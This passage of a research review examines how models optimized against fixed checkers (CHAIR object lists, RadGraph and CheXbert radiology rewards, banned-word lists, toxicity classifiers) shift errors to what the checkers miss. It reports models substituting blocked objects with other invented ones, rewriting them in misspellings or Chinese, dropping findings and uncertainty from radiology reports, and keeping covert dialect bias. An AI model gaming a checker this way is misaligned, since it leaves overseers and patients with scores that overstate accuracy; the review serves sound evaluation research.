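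For the rest, the models answered yes, often about as confidently as for real objects. CLOSE therefore adds a second signal, computed from the model's internal activity. If $p$ is the model's probability of answering yes and $s$ is the risk according to the second signal, the combined risk of a mention is

$$r = 0.7\,R(1-p) + 0.3\,R(s),$$

where $R$ ranks a value among those of earlier mentions. The user chooses what share of mentions to refuse, and CLOSE refuses those with the highest combined risk. Ranks make the setting comparable across models. To refuse 35 percent of mentions using $p$ alone, the threshold would have to be 0.75 for LLaVA-1.5-7B but 0.9999 for Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer open model.

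When a word is first refused in a sentence, CLOSE deletes only that word. If it intervenes again in the same sentence, it goes back to the start of the noun phrase. At the fifth intervention, it ends the sentence early or deletes it.

The 500-image test mentioned earlier used Qwen3-VL-8B and pictures from AMBER, with CLOSE refusing 35 percent of the mentions it checked. One run checked only AMBER's official vocabulary, which is several times as long as CHAIR's. Another used a wide vocabulary of 21,451 concrete nouns from WordNet, a lexical database. The judge in both blind passes was Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model from Anthropic. Wang and Lai counted an object as hallucinated only if both passes found it absent, and as real only if both found it present:

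| Vocabulary checked | Hallucinated, covered | Hallucinated, uncovered | Hallucinated, total | Real, covered | Real, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 159 | 153 | 312 | 2,778 | 2,972 |
| Official | 0 | 210 | 210 | 2,002 | 2,938 |
| Wide | 2 | 7 | 9 | 2,311 | 2,035 |

"Covered" here means on AMBER's official list, even in the run with the wide vocabulary. The displacement ratio for the official list is 0.36, with a 95 percent interval of 0.18 to 0.53 if we treat the fall of 159 as exact.

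The rise came from the model being wrong more often about objects that the list did not cover, not from mentioning more of them. It mentioned 3,125 such objects before and 3,148 after, counting both real and hallucinated ones, but the hallucinated share rose from 4.9 to 6.7 percent.

Blocking with the official vocabulary removed 14 percent of the real objects, or about eight for each error removed. The wide vocabulary removed 1,404 real objects, or 24 percent, but it also removed 303 errors, so fewer than five real objects were lost per error. It even kept more of the real objects on the official list than the narrower check did. The system still blocked about 35 percent of the mentions it checked, but some of those were now nouns outside the official list.

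These counts are less certain than they look because the judge was an AI model. Its two passes agreed on 96 percent of the nouns for which both verdicts were clear, but the same model could have made the same mistakes twice. Wang and Lai also excluded almost a quarter of the 9,403 judged items because the verdicts conflicted or at least one was unclear. If the unclear cases were spread unevenly between the runs, the true rise could be noticeably larger or smaller than 57.

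An earlier test on 100 development images, with a single judging pass, included a second model. The ratios below follow from its counts with the official vocabulary:

| Model | Mentions refused | Covered errors | Uncovered errors | Displacement ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20% | 38 → 5 | 47 → 53 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 35% | 38 → 0 | 47 → 49 | 0.05 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 57 → 4 | 18 → 25 | 0.13 |
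| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 40% | 57 → 3 | 18 → 33 | 0.28 |

Uncovered errors rose in all four cases, but some of the increases are tiny. Displacement increased with stricter blocking in LLaVA-1.5-7B but decreased in Qwen3-VL-8B, so these images don't clearly show how strictness affects displacement. The larger test is better evidence that displacement occurs, but it covers only one model at one setting.

These experiments are also poor evidence about training, because CLOSE does not change the tendency that causes an error, while training of the kind Compagnoni and colleagues used can weaken it.

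### How refused objects come back

Qwen3-VL-8B first described a small black appliance in a picture of a kitchen as "possibly a coffee maker or toaster". CLOSE, this time checking CHAIR's list, rejected "toaster" and the model's next two attempts, "oven" and "microwave". The model then wrote "blender". The picture contains neither a coffee maker nor a blender, and neither is on CHAIR's list. The caption still named two wrong appliances, but the number that CHAIR could detect had fallen from one to zero.

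This is a clear case of substitution, and earlier work suggests why it happens. Rohrbach and colleagues found that models that hallucinate more tend to make errors predictable from the preceding words alone. For a caption that wrongly ended "broccoli and a fork", a language model without access to the picture ranked "fork" as the most likely last word, followed by "spoon" and "bowl". Banning "fork" would make the captioning model more likely to write "spoon" without giving it any evidence of a spoon.

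A replacement can also be wrong without naming a new object. After CLOSE rejected a mention of a handbag in a restaurant scene, LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote that bottles "are scattered around the table", though only one bottle is visible. CHAIR counts the mention as correct because "bottle" is on the list and a bottle is in the picture.

Models sometimes write a refused object in a different form. For example, "bowl" became "bowel" and later "bowels", and "microwave" became "microwaving". Other captions contained "banannas" or "hand bag". In 83 captions for the 1,004 AMBER images, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote a refused object in Chinese. Wang and Lai stopped this by blocking non-English characters after the first refusal. Such rewordings can make a blocking method look better than it is, because a checker that matches exact words may count one fewer hallucination even though the caption still refers to the same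 absent object.

Wang and Lai's answer is a *recognition table*, which links misspellings, split words, synonyms and narrower terms to the object they stand for. When a refused object returns in one of these forms, CLOSE blocks it again. Wang and Lai compared the system with and without the table on two models and two datasets, using 100 images for each combination. The table reduced the number of captions in which a refused object returned in another form from 49 to 5. In three of the four combinations, it also removed between 7 and 21 real objects from the captions.

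The table is still needed with a wider vocabulary, because a list of correctly spelled words does not include misspellings such as "banannas". In a separate test of LLaVA-1.5-7B on 100 images, 11 captions still brought back a refused object when CLOSE used the wide vocabulary without the table, and none did when it used both. The table deliberately allows vague and more general words, because blocking them would remove too many real objects. A model can therefore still replace an invented toaster with an invented "appliance".

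### CHAIR's false alarms

CHAIR originally counted 440 hallucinations in Qwen3-VL-8B's captions for 500 COCO images. When CLOSE refused 35 percent of mentions, the count fell to 137, but CHAIR had wrongly counted 123 of those as hallucinations.

Seventy of CHAIR's errors came from the word "orange", which it counts as the fruit even when a caption describes an orange cat. Another 50 came mostly from verb forms. CHAIR's script reduces "seated" to "seat", which it treats as a chair, and "tied" to "tie", which it treats as clothing. Two came from phrases such as "no dog", which correctly report that an object is absent, and one had another cause.

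CLOSE could not reduce these false alarms because it uses stricter rules to identify objects in captions. It does not treat "seated" as an object, so it never queries the model about a chair. The original captions contained 127 such miscounts, almost the same number as the final captions. Their share of CHAIR's total rose from 29 to 90 percent because most of the other flagged items were removed. Someone who saw only the final count of 137 would think that many hallucinations remained.

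Many of the other flagged items were doubtful too. After removing the 127 miscounts, Wang and Lai had Claude Opus 5.5 check the remaining 313 against the images in two passes. Only 58 were confirmed in both passes as naming an object that was absent. In 114 cases the word meant something else, as when CHAIR counted the "vessel" in "vessel sink" as a boat. In another 74 the object was in the image or was a borderline example of its category. The verdicts on the rest were undecided or inconsistent. Of the 14 flagged items that remained after blocking, none was confirmed in both passes.

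False alarms on this scale would distort a displacement ratio. CHAIR's count fell by 303, but confirmed hallucinations fell by only 58, so dividing a rise in uncovered errors by 303 instead of 58 would make displacement look about five times smaller. The counts in the AMBER experiment do not have this problem because the judge checked covered and uncovered nouns in the same way.

False alarms also matter when CHAIR provides the training signal, because a model could improve its score by avoiding the word "seated". The size of this problem depends on the model's style. The same rules removed 127 of Qwen3-VL-8B's 440 flagged items but only 9 of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 431, partly because LLaVA's captions are much shorter and rarely use "orange" as a colour.

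### Attributes and relations

Even a complete list of objects would not cover their colours, numbers and positions, so optimization could shift errors to those details as well. With the official vocabulary, captions in the 500-image test mentioned about 15 percent fewer objects, but over the full AMBER set the same setting shortened captions by only 5 percent. The model may have replaced some of the objects with more description, which the judges did not check. Compagnoni and colleagues also did not measure attribute or relation errors after training on CHAIR.

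*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) provides indirect evidence. It identifies internal pathways that contribute to wrong answers about whether an object is in a picture, and intervenes on them. The same intervention, applied without adjustment to questions about relations and attributes, reduced relation errors by 36 to 47 percent in three of the five models. It reduced attribute errors by 23 percent in one model and 17 percent in another, and did not affect them in the other three. Object and relation errors therefore seem to share more of their causes than object and attribute errors do.

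*NoLan* (2026) describes a method that weakens a model's reliance on language priors, the expectations it forms from text alone. Those expectations can make a model mention a suitcase that isn't there when it describes a picture of a taxi. The method reduced object errors and improved results on attributes in all the models tested. It doesn't use an object list, so nothing in it favours listed objects over other details.

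Neither study found that fixing object errors made attribute errors worse, but both changed how the model produces answers in general. A list-based reward scores only the words it can match to its list, so it might not have the same benefits. If attribute errors have partly separate causes, as the pathway experiment suggests, they are more likely than object errors to remain.

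## Radiology reports scored by a fixed set of findings

Radiologists write a short report on each chest X-ray they read, and developers are training models to draft these reports. Details that matter little in an ordinary caption, such as whether a lump in the lung is growing or shrinking, can change a patient's treatment. Most automatic checkers reduce the model's draft and the radiologist's report on the same image to a fixed set of findings or terms, then compare the two.

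One model rewarded only on a narrow score learned to write very short reports that left out findings. Broader rewards also improved scores not used in training. Radiologists have graded some trained models, but not the same model before and after reinforcement learning, so most of the evidence on errors the reward does not check comes from other automatic checkers.

### How CheXbert and RadGraph score a report

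CheXbert is a language model that reads a report and gives each of 14 labels one of four states: present, absent, uncertain or not mentioned. The labels include pneumonia, fracture, lung lesion, pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and pneumothorax (air around a lung, which can make it collapse). *REVA-PO* (Guo, Tahir and Wang, 2026) uses CheXpert, an older program with the same 14 labels, and counts "present" as 1 and the other three states as 0, so "possible pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" both count as 0.

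RadGraph keeps more of the report. Radiologists marked up 500 reports by hand, and a model trained on them extracts *entities* from new ones. An entity is either a body part or an observation, and RadGraph marks each observation as present, absent or uncertain. It also extracts relations between entities, such as "small" modifying "effusion".

Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards*, turned RadGraph into a reward. If a draft has $g$ entities, the radiologist's report has $r$, and $m$ of them match, the score is

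$$F = \frac{2m}{g+r}.$$

In the simplest version, two entities match if they have the same words and the same mark. The *partial* version also checks whether each entity has any relation, and the *complete* version checks the relation's type and target.

Suppose a radiologist writes this invented report: "Small right pleural effusion, decreased since the last scan. Large left lung nodule, increased. Free air under the diaphragm. Possible pneumonia. No pneumothorax." Free air under the diaphragm can mean a perforated bowel, and none of the 14 labels covers it. Here is how the two checkers would treat drafts with one error each:

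| Error in the draft | CheXbert | RadGraph, partial version |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the effusion large | Missed | One entity missing |
| Swaps the sizes of the effusion and the nodule | Missed | Missed |
| Says the effusion grew and the nodule shrank | Missed | Missed |
| Leaves out the free air | Missed | Several entities missing |
| Says there is no pneumonia | Missed if only "present" counts | One entity with the wrong mark |
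| Says there is a pneumothorax | Caught | One entity with the wrong mark |
| Repeats a mistake the radiologist made | Missed | Missed |

RadGraph registers several errors that CheXbert misses, but the size of the penalty has little to do with how harmful the error is. If it extracts 15 entities from the invented report, a draft that wrongly calls the effusion increased loses only the word "decreased", because "increased" already appears in the report, and scores 28/29, or 0.97. A draft that replaces "decreased" with the synonym "smaller" scores 28/30, or 0.93. A draft that swaps the two comparisons, so that a growing nodule seems to be shrinking, scores 1. The complete version would catch the swap, but it also penalizes harmless differences in wording more.

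GREEN, a newer checker, uses a language model to compare the two reports. It weighs matched findings against clinically significant errors, including false findings, missed findings, and mistakes about location, severity or change since an earlier scan. It therefore covers most of the errors in the table, but it still relies on the radiologist's report being right.

Some rewards cover much less. In *DobicVLM* (2026), 30 percent of the reward depends on how many terms from a fixed anatomical list the report mentions. One of the terms is "costophrenic angles", the lower corners of the lungs. A report gets the same credit for mentioning them whether it calls them sharp or blunted, although blunting is a sign of fluid.

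### Training on RadGraph alone or on a broader reward

*Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues, December 2025) compared four rewards by training the same version of RadVLM, a model for chest X-rays, with each reward using GRPO. One reward, RadCliQ, combines RadGraph and CheXbert with BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. Another, GLEU, measures how many short word sequences two texts share. ROUGE-L, used only for evaluation, also measures overlap in wording.

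| Reward | RadGraph | CheXbert, pooled | CheXbert, label average | BERTScore | ROUGE-L | GREEN | RadCliQ (lower is better) | Characters per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 49.0 | 30.5 | 53.3 | 26.0 | 29.1 | 1.14 | 207 |
| RadGraph | 20.1 | 34.1 | 18.4 | 48.8 | 22.8 | 23.5 | 1.20 | 93 |
| RadCliQ | 25.8 | 57.0 | 33.4 | 59.2 | 29.9 | 32.7 | 0.86 | 171 |
| BERTScore | 23.9 | 56.5 | 35.1 | 61.6 | 29.0 | 33.1 | 0.93 | 206 |
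| GLEU | 25.3 | 56.0 | 35.1 | 59.2 | 29.8 | 33.7 | 0.92 | 209 |

The pooled CheXbert score counts all labels together, so common findings dominate it, while the label average gives each label equal weight.

Training on RadGraph alone more than halved the length of the reports and made every other score worse. The RadGraph score itself rose by only 1.1 points, compared with 6.8 with RadCliQ as the reward. One reason may be that the reward was the complete version of RadGraph, while the table shows the partial one. Because the score for covered errors barely improved, this looks more like failed training than a trade of covered errors for uncovered ones.

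Omission can still hide errors from a checker, since a report that never mentions a nodule can't get its size wrong. RadGraph penalizes omissions, but not always enough. Adding an entity to a draft raises the expected score only if its chance of matching is above $F/2$, where $F$ is the draft's current score. If a draft on a nearly normal scan scores 0.6, the model gains by mentioning a suspected nodule only if the chance of a match is above 30 percent. A doctor would want to know about the nodule even if the chance were much lower. But average scores are near 0.2, which usually puts the threshold at about 10 percent, so this incentive probably doesn't explain the whole drop in length. Outputs can also shrink when the reward checks only their format.

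Delbrouck and colleagues warned that a reward based only on entities would encourage ungrammatical strings of terms, so they gave RadGraph and BERTScore equal weight in the reward. The median generated report was 25 percent shorter than the radiologists' before training with this reward and 7 percent shorter afterward.

However, their model stopped expressing uncertainty. Before training, it reproduced 3 percent of the observations that radiologists had marked as uncertain, and afterwards it reproduced none. It turned 30 percent of them into definite statements that something was present or absent. RadGraph covers this error, but uncertain observations are rare, so the model probably lost little reward by getting them wrong.

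In the RadVLM experiment, training with the RadCliQ reward raised GREEN, which was not part of the reward, from 29.1 to 32.7. Added length can inflate GREEN, but it doesn't explain this rise because the reports became shorter. Some errors that CheXbert misses, such as wrong severity, may therefore have become rarer too. The result is little evidence about wrong comparisons, because Gundersen and colleagues had removed references to earlier scans from the test reports. GREEN is also a score, not an error count, so it can't be used to calculate a displacement ratio.

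BERTScore and GLEU also improved all the scores, without using a list of medical findings. Both compare the whole text, so matching almost any part of the radiologist's report earns a little credit.

### A higher score for an incoherent report

In July 2026, Guo and colleagues gave an example in which RadGraph scores an incoherent draft higher than a coherent one. The radiologist's report describes clear lungs, no effusion or pneumonia, a normal heart size and intact bones. A coherent draft with nearly the same content scores 0.50, while a jumble of repeated terms, including "pneumonia no no no effusion effusion no", scores 0.75.

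False alarms help explain the result. The coherent draft mentions the "cardiac silhouette" and "osseous abnormalities" where the radiologist wrote "heart size" and "bony structures", so these words don't match. The jumble reuses the radiologist's own words, and RadGraph does not check grammar. BLEU, which measures shared word sequences, gives the coherent draft 0.167 and the jumble 0.029.

The example shows that the score can reward nonsense, but not that training leads a model to write nonsense. When Guo and colleagues trained a model on RadGraph, its BLEU-4 score rose slightly, from 0.118 to 0.123, and its CheXpert score rose from 0.474 to 0.480. Neither score would be likely to rise if the model had learned to write jumbled text.

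Two features of their method may have prevented the collapse that Gundersen and colleagues saw. The penalty for drifting from the reference model was at least five times as large. The method also reset the model every few epochs to its best earlier version, judged mostly by measures of wording, so a version that wrote fragments would probably not have been kept. Using BLEU-4 as the reward worked better still, raising the CheXpert score to 0.506 and the RadGraph score from 0.220 to 0.246.

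A reward can also check the findings in a report without checking where they are. Musinguzi, Katumba and Mitra (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to draw a box around each region of the chest and describe it before writing the report. When they rewarded only the boxes, the model placed them well but repeated the same finding for different regions. When they rewarded only the findings, using RadGraph, the final reports scored 20.3 on RadGraph, lower than with neither reward (21.2) or with both (23.7). They suggest that the model had received credit for findings it attached to the wrong region.

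These differences are small, and it is unclear which reward produced the lowest score. The paper reports identical results for another setup that also rewarded the boxes but set no minimum accuracy for them.

### Evidence from wider checkers and radiologists

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning*, trained the model UniRG-CXR on a reward similar to RadCliQ and had GPT-4 count the clinical errors in its reports. When this count was not part of the reward, errors fluctuated during training without a consistent fall, which is closer to residue than the GREEN result above. When Liu and colleagues added the count to the reward, errors fell steadily, but the count was then no longer an independent measure.

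They also had four radiologists count errors in reports from UniRG-CXR and three other models:

| Model | All errors per report | Clinically significant false findings | Clinically significant omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 3.33 | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| MedVersa | 3.11 | 0.43 | 1.18 |
| GPT-5 | 2.58 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| UniRG-CXR | 2.49 | 0.29 | 0.88 |

UniRG-CXR had the fewest errors of each kind. Omissions were three times as common as false findings in its reports and twice as common in GPT-5's. But without error counts from before reinforcement learning, this doesn't show that the training turned false findings into omissions.

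*Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) does compare a model's automatic scores before and after such training. The training rewarded the model, ARIVE, for its CheXbert and RadGraph scores and for locating the right regions. Huang, Lin and colleagues also scored the reports with SRR-BERT, which has 55 labels and was not part of the reward. On a general set of X-rays, the pooled CheXbert score rose from 55.0 to 60.3 and the SRR-BERT score from 50.1 to 51.5. Most of the improvement may therefore have been in the 14 rewarded labels. But on a set of only abnormal X-rays, both scores rose by 3.1 points. GREEN, which they measured only on the general set, rose from 32.0 to 36.0.

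A radiologist then graded reports on 100 cases from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them. ARIVE's reports averaged 3.47 and those from Qwen3.5, a much larger general-purpose model, averaged 3.51, although ARIVE had scored higher on every automatic clinical measure. The original radiologists' reports averaged 3.88.

Qwen3.5's reports contained 216 observations that were missing from the original reports, and ARIVE's contained 66. The automatic checkers penalize these observations, but Huang and colleagues suggest that the radiologist may have accepted some of them after looking at the image. If so, the checkers penalized correct findings, and training on their scores could teach a model to omit those findings.

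## Word lists and toxicity classifiers in content moderation

Companies that run forums and chatbots use automatic checkers to keep out insults, threats and slurs. The simplest is a list of banned words. C4, a large collection of web text for training language models, was filtered with such a list. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) points out that this also removes harmless uses of the listed words. A word list also misses insults made of ordinary words. Toxicity classifiers, which score a whole passage, catch some of those insults, but they also miss some toxic passages and flag some harmless ones.

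Blocking a list of words during generation made one language model more likely to make an error that the list didn't cover. Filtering with toxicity classifiers produced text that human raters also judged less toxic, but it made models worse at handling language by and about minorities. Training that suppressed openly racist answers mostly left hidden prejudice unchanged, although one comparison found a large increase.

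### Word lists and the game of Taboo

In the party game Taboo, a player describes a target word for others to guess without using five related words printed on the card. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) copied 194 cards from an Italian edition and had two small open models, Google's Gemma 3 4B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, write the descriptions. They ran gpt-oss-20b both with and without reasoning before the answer.

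They compared several ways of enforcing the list. In the simplest, they prompted the model to avoid the forbidden words and any word with the same root. An *advance ban* stopped the model from writing any fragment that looked like the start of a forbidden word. A *word-by-word check* let the model finish each word, then compared the word's stem with the list. If the stem matched, the check went back and blocked that choice at that position.

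The models could also fail by writing the target word itself, which ends the game. The target was not on the list of forbidden words, and the prompt did not tell the models to avoid it, so this was an uncovered error. All figures are percentages of descriptions:

| Model | Method | Followed all rules | Used a forbidden word or a relative | Gave away the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | None | 34.0 | 64.4 | 1.5 |
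| Gemma | Instruction | 91.2 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| Gemma | Advance ban | 98.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Gemma | Word-by-word check | 96.4 | 0 | 3.6 |
| gpt-oss, no reasoning | None | 24.7 | 70.1 | 12.9 |
| gpt-oss, no reasoning | Instruction | 72.2 | 24.7 | 3.1 |
| gpt-oss, no reasoning | Advance ban | 82.5 | 0 | 17.5 |
| gpt-oss, no reasoning | Word-by-word check | 82.0 | 0.5 | 17.5 |
| gpt-oss, reasoning | None | 34.0 | 63.4 | 4.1 |
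| gpt-oss, reasoning | Instruction | 97.4 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| gpt-oss, reasoning | Advance ban | 92.3 | 0 | 7.7 |
| gpt-oss, reasoning | Word-by-word check | 87.1 | 1.5 | 12.4 |

The instruction made gpt-oss less likely to give away the target, perhaps because a list of forbidden words makes the game recognisable. Blocking made gpt-oss more likely to give it away. With reasoning and the word-by-word check, the number of descriptions that gave away the target rose from 8 to 24, a displacement ratio of 0.13. Without reasoning, it rose from 25 to 34, which could easily be chance. Gemma's numbers are too small to support much of a conclusion. For gpt-oss with reasoning, the instruction worked better than either kind of blocking.

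Readers also guessed the target more often when the model had been blocked from writing the forbidden words (38 percent) than when it had only been instructed to avoid them (23 percent). Candussio and colleagues suggest that blocking pushes a model towards less obvious but more precise phrases, while a model that has to avoid the words on its own becomes vague. The percentages match 24 correct guesses out of 63 and 15 out of 64, so the difference is uncertain, and any description that contained the target would have been easy to guess. Readers did far better with descriptions by other people, guessing 85 percent of the written ones and 95 percent of the spontaneous ones.

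Some descriptions had errors that no word list could detect. About 6 percent of those generated under blocking drifted out of Italian, while those generated under instruction stayed in Italian. Captioning models similarly sometimes wrote a refused object in Chinese. Under blocking, Gemma described semolina as a small drop of liquid, often salty, "like a tear or a light rain". Across all methods, Candussio and colleagues judged 25 of 160 descriptions inappropriate.

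They also tried weakening the model's internal representations of the forbidden words, on Gemma only. The model then followed the rules in just 56 percent of its descriptions, and 45 percent of those that people read contained text in other languages.

A broader ban produced false alarms. One card's target was "accipicchia", a mild Italian exclamation, and its forbidden list included the phrase "per la miseria". Because the phrase contains "per" and "la", the common words for "for" and "the", the advance ban removed 2,171 fragments from the model's vocabulary, including the start of "larghezza" ("width"). The word-by-word check avoided this problem because it intervened only when the model had finished a forbidden word.

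A Taboo player is supposed to convey an idea without using the listed words, whereas a moderator wants to remove the idea as well as the words. The experiment therefore shows that models can often work around a word list when the task calls for it, but it does not measure how often they would do so when the task does not.

People on moderated platforms sometimes use coded spellings for words they expect a filter to remove, so a count of banned words can fall while the conversation continues. This resembles the way model errors shift to what a checker does not cover, except that the users choose their spellings deliberately.

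### What toxicity classifiers miss and wrongly flag

Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, estimates the probability that a text is toxic, meaning rude or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion. A text that scores 0.7 on its scale of 0 to 1 is therefore more likely to be toxic than one that scores 0.5, but not necessarily nastier.

Welbl and colleagues tested three ways of using classifiers on a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. They removed high-scoring documents from the training data, and in the strictest version kept only 22 percent of them. They filtered outputs by drawing up to four continuations of a prompt and stopping at the first that a second classifier scored below 0.01. They also steered the model's internal activity away from toxicity while it was writing. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least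 one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5 on Perspective API:

| Method | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 87% |
| Strictest filtering of training data | 17% | 41% |
| Filtering of outputs | 5% | 31% |
| All three methods | 1% | 8% |

At least three human raters judged each of 300 continuations per setting, and their average toxicity ratings fell roughly in step with the automatic score. People can recognise insults that a classifier misses, so a large undetected rise in openly toxic text is unlikely. However, the raters judged one continuation at a time, so they would not have noticed a stereotype visible only across many texts.

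Toxicity scores became less reliable as the interventions became stronger. Welbl and colleagues found that, among continuations scoring above 0.75, people considered far fewer toxic than the scores implied. After the strongest interventions, most of these continuations were false alarms, as with the objects that CHAIR still flagged after blocking. After the strictest filtering of training data, 30 percent of the texts that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Lowering the scores further at that point might mostly remove harmless text.

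*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) traces such false alarms to the classifiers' training data. Many toxic comments attack minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear often in the toxic examples. Annotators are also often unfamiliar with African American English (AAE) and label harmless sentences in it as toxic. A model trained to avoid whatever the classifier flags will therefore learn to avoid some harmless language too.

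### The cost for text by and about minorities

Both groups measured this cost by how well a model predicts existing text. A model's *loss* on a text of $n$ tokens (words or pieces of words) is

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Higher values mean worse predictions. Before any filtering, the model of Welbl and colleagues had a loss of 5.53 on tweets in AAE and 4.77 on tweets in white-aligned English, the language more typical of white users. The difference of 0.76 means that it gave a typical token in the AAE tweets about half as much probability. That disadvantage was already there, and filtering the training data increased it.

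Filtering also affected groups unequally. The original model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414, but the filtered models did worse on sentences about women than on those about men. Text about Hispanic Americans started with the lowest loss of any ethnic group tested and had the largest increase. The strictest filter left much less training data, which probably explains part of the general decline but doesn't obviously explain the gap between text about women and text about men.

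Optimization added these errors, since the baseline in each comparison is the same model design without the filter. They occur because the model loses correct outputs that the checker wrongly rejects, not because of substitution, reallocation or selection.

Loss can also hide the harm. Suppose a filter lets through at least a share $\varepsilon$ of every kind of text. After filtering, the probability of any text is at least $\varepsilon$ times what it was before, so the loss rises by at most

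$$-\frac{\ln \varepsilon}{n}.$$

A filter that discarded 99 percent of 100-token texts about women would raise the loss on those texts by at most 0.046. Welbl and colleagues therefore warn against treating a small difference in loss as evidence of fairness, although a large one is evidence of bias.

Xu and colleagues tested four methods of making GPT-2 less toxic and reported the model's *perplexity*, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss. Steering the model away from toxicity with one method multiplied its perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. They also varied the strength of another method, GeDi. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on white-aligned English, and at GeDi's strongest setting the ratio rose to almost 400. A model at that setting predicts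 almost any text badly, so the trend matters more than the final number.

They also asked crowdworkers to compare continuations of 50 AAE prompts and 50 white-aligned ones. All four methods made the text less toxic than GPT-2's, but quality fell more for AAE prompts. Crowdworkers chose GeDi's text as the more relevant only half as often for AAE prompts as for white-aligned ones. Welbl and colleagues rated quality on a general set of prompts and found differences of at most 4 percent, but an average over mostly standard English can easily hide a loss that falls on one dialect.

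The classifiers also exaggerate how toxic the responses to AAE are. Welbl and colleagues used tweets to prompt a model. Even after the strictest filtering of its training data, Perspective API flagged at least one continuation for 22 percent of the AAE tweets and 14 percent of the white-aligned ones. Human raters judged 100 continuations for each dialect and gave average toxicity scores of 0.02 for AAE and 0.04 for white-aligned English, a difference well within the margin of error. Before filtering, the averages were 0.11 and 0.10. By the human ratings, toxicity fell at least as much for users of AAE, even though the model became worse at their dialect.

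These experiments used small, older models, but the bias also appears in newer checkers. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) reports biases against African American Language in reward models, which score outputs when developers train on human preferences. Toxicity classifiers also still have gaps in coverage. *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2023) found that language models can produce toxic text that these classifiers rate as harmless.

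### Overt and covert bias

A model shows *overt* bias if it speaks badly of a group that the prompt names, and *covert* bias if it treats people worse because of a cue such as their dialect, without any mention of the group. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) argue that developers filter data and train on human feedback to remove overt racism, but have no comparable measures against the covert kind. Common feedback datasets, for instance, contain no examples that would teach a model to treat two dialects equally.

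To measure covert prejudice, Hofmann and colleagues adapted a technique from linguistics. They put tweets in African American English and their Standard American English translations into prompts like "a person who says … tends to be", then compared the probabilities the model assigned to various adjectives as the next word. One pair was "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". Because both versions meant the same thing, any difference had to come from the dialect. Comparing unrelated tweets in the two dialects gave similar results.

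Across 12 versions of five models, the adjectives most associated with African American English were more negative than any stereotypes about African Americans that psychologists had recorded since 1933. Three early models shared "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid" with the human lists from 1933 and 1951. When the prompts named African Americans, the same models gave much more positive adjectives.

The prejudice also affected decisions in hypothetical trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said. The models convicted 68.7 percent of defendants who spoke AAE and 62.1 percent of those who spoke standard English. In murder cases, they chose death over life in prison for 27.7 percent of AAE speakers and 22.8 percent of standard English speakers. The comparison isolates the effect of dialect, although no court would decide a case this way. It shows that the models had covert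 bias, but not that training against overt bias caused it.

Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which it trained with feedback. Overt stereotypes were weaker and more favourable in GPT-3.5. The strength of covert stereotypes rose from 0.153 to 0.187, which could well be chance ($p = 0.3$). Their favourability, on a scale from −2 to 2, went from −1.15 to −1.03 ($p = 0.6$), at most a slight improvement. The gap between overt and covert bias widened because overt bias improved, so the covert bias was left over from before rather than displaced from the overt kind. In their discussion, Hofmann and colleagues claim that models trained with human feedback show stronger covert prejudice, which goes further than this test supports.

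The test used only nine prompts and could have missed a modest increase. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 also differ in more ways than human feedback. But the result fits what Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, one of the researchers, said in Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI*, that companies have "just gotten better at the things that they've been critiqued for".

Several later studies found covert dialect bias in newer models. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits. All three rated the AAE versions as less articulate, by 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations, and less favourably on nearly every other trait. The differences generally grew when the models saw both versions at once, as they might when ranking job applicants. In DeepSeek-V3, the differences grew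 by about half on average.

Kondapally and colleagues found that side-by-side ratings by DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini became more biased when the prompt said which dialect each tweet was in. They present this as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues' earlier work, but the two experiments define "overt" differently. Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans without showing any text, whereas Kondapally and colleagues showed the text and named its dialect. A model could have learned to speak well of a group while still rating its dialect badly. When models rated each tweet separately, naming the dialect reduced the bias in DeepSeek-V3 and Llama.

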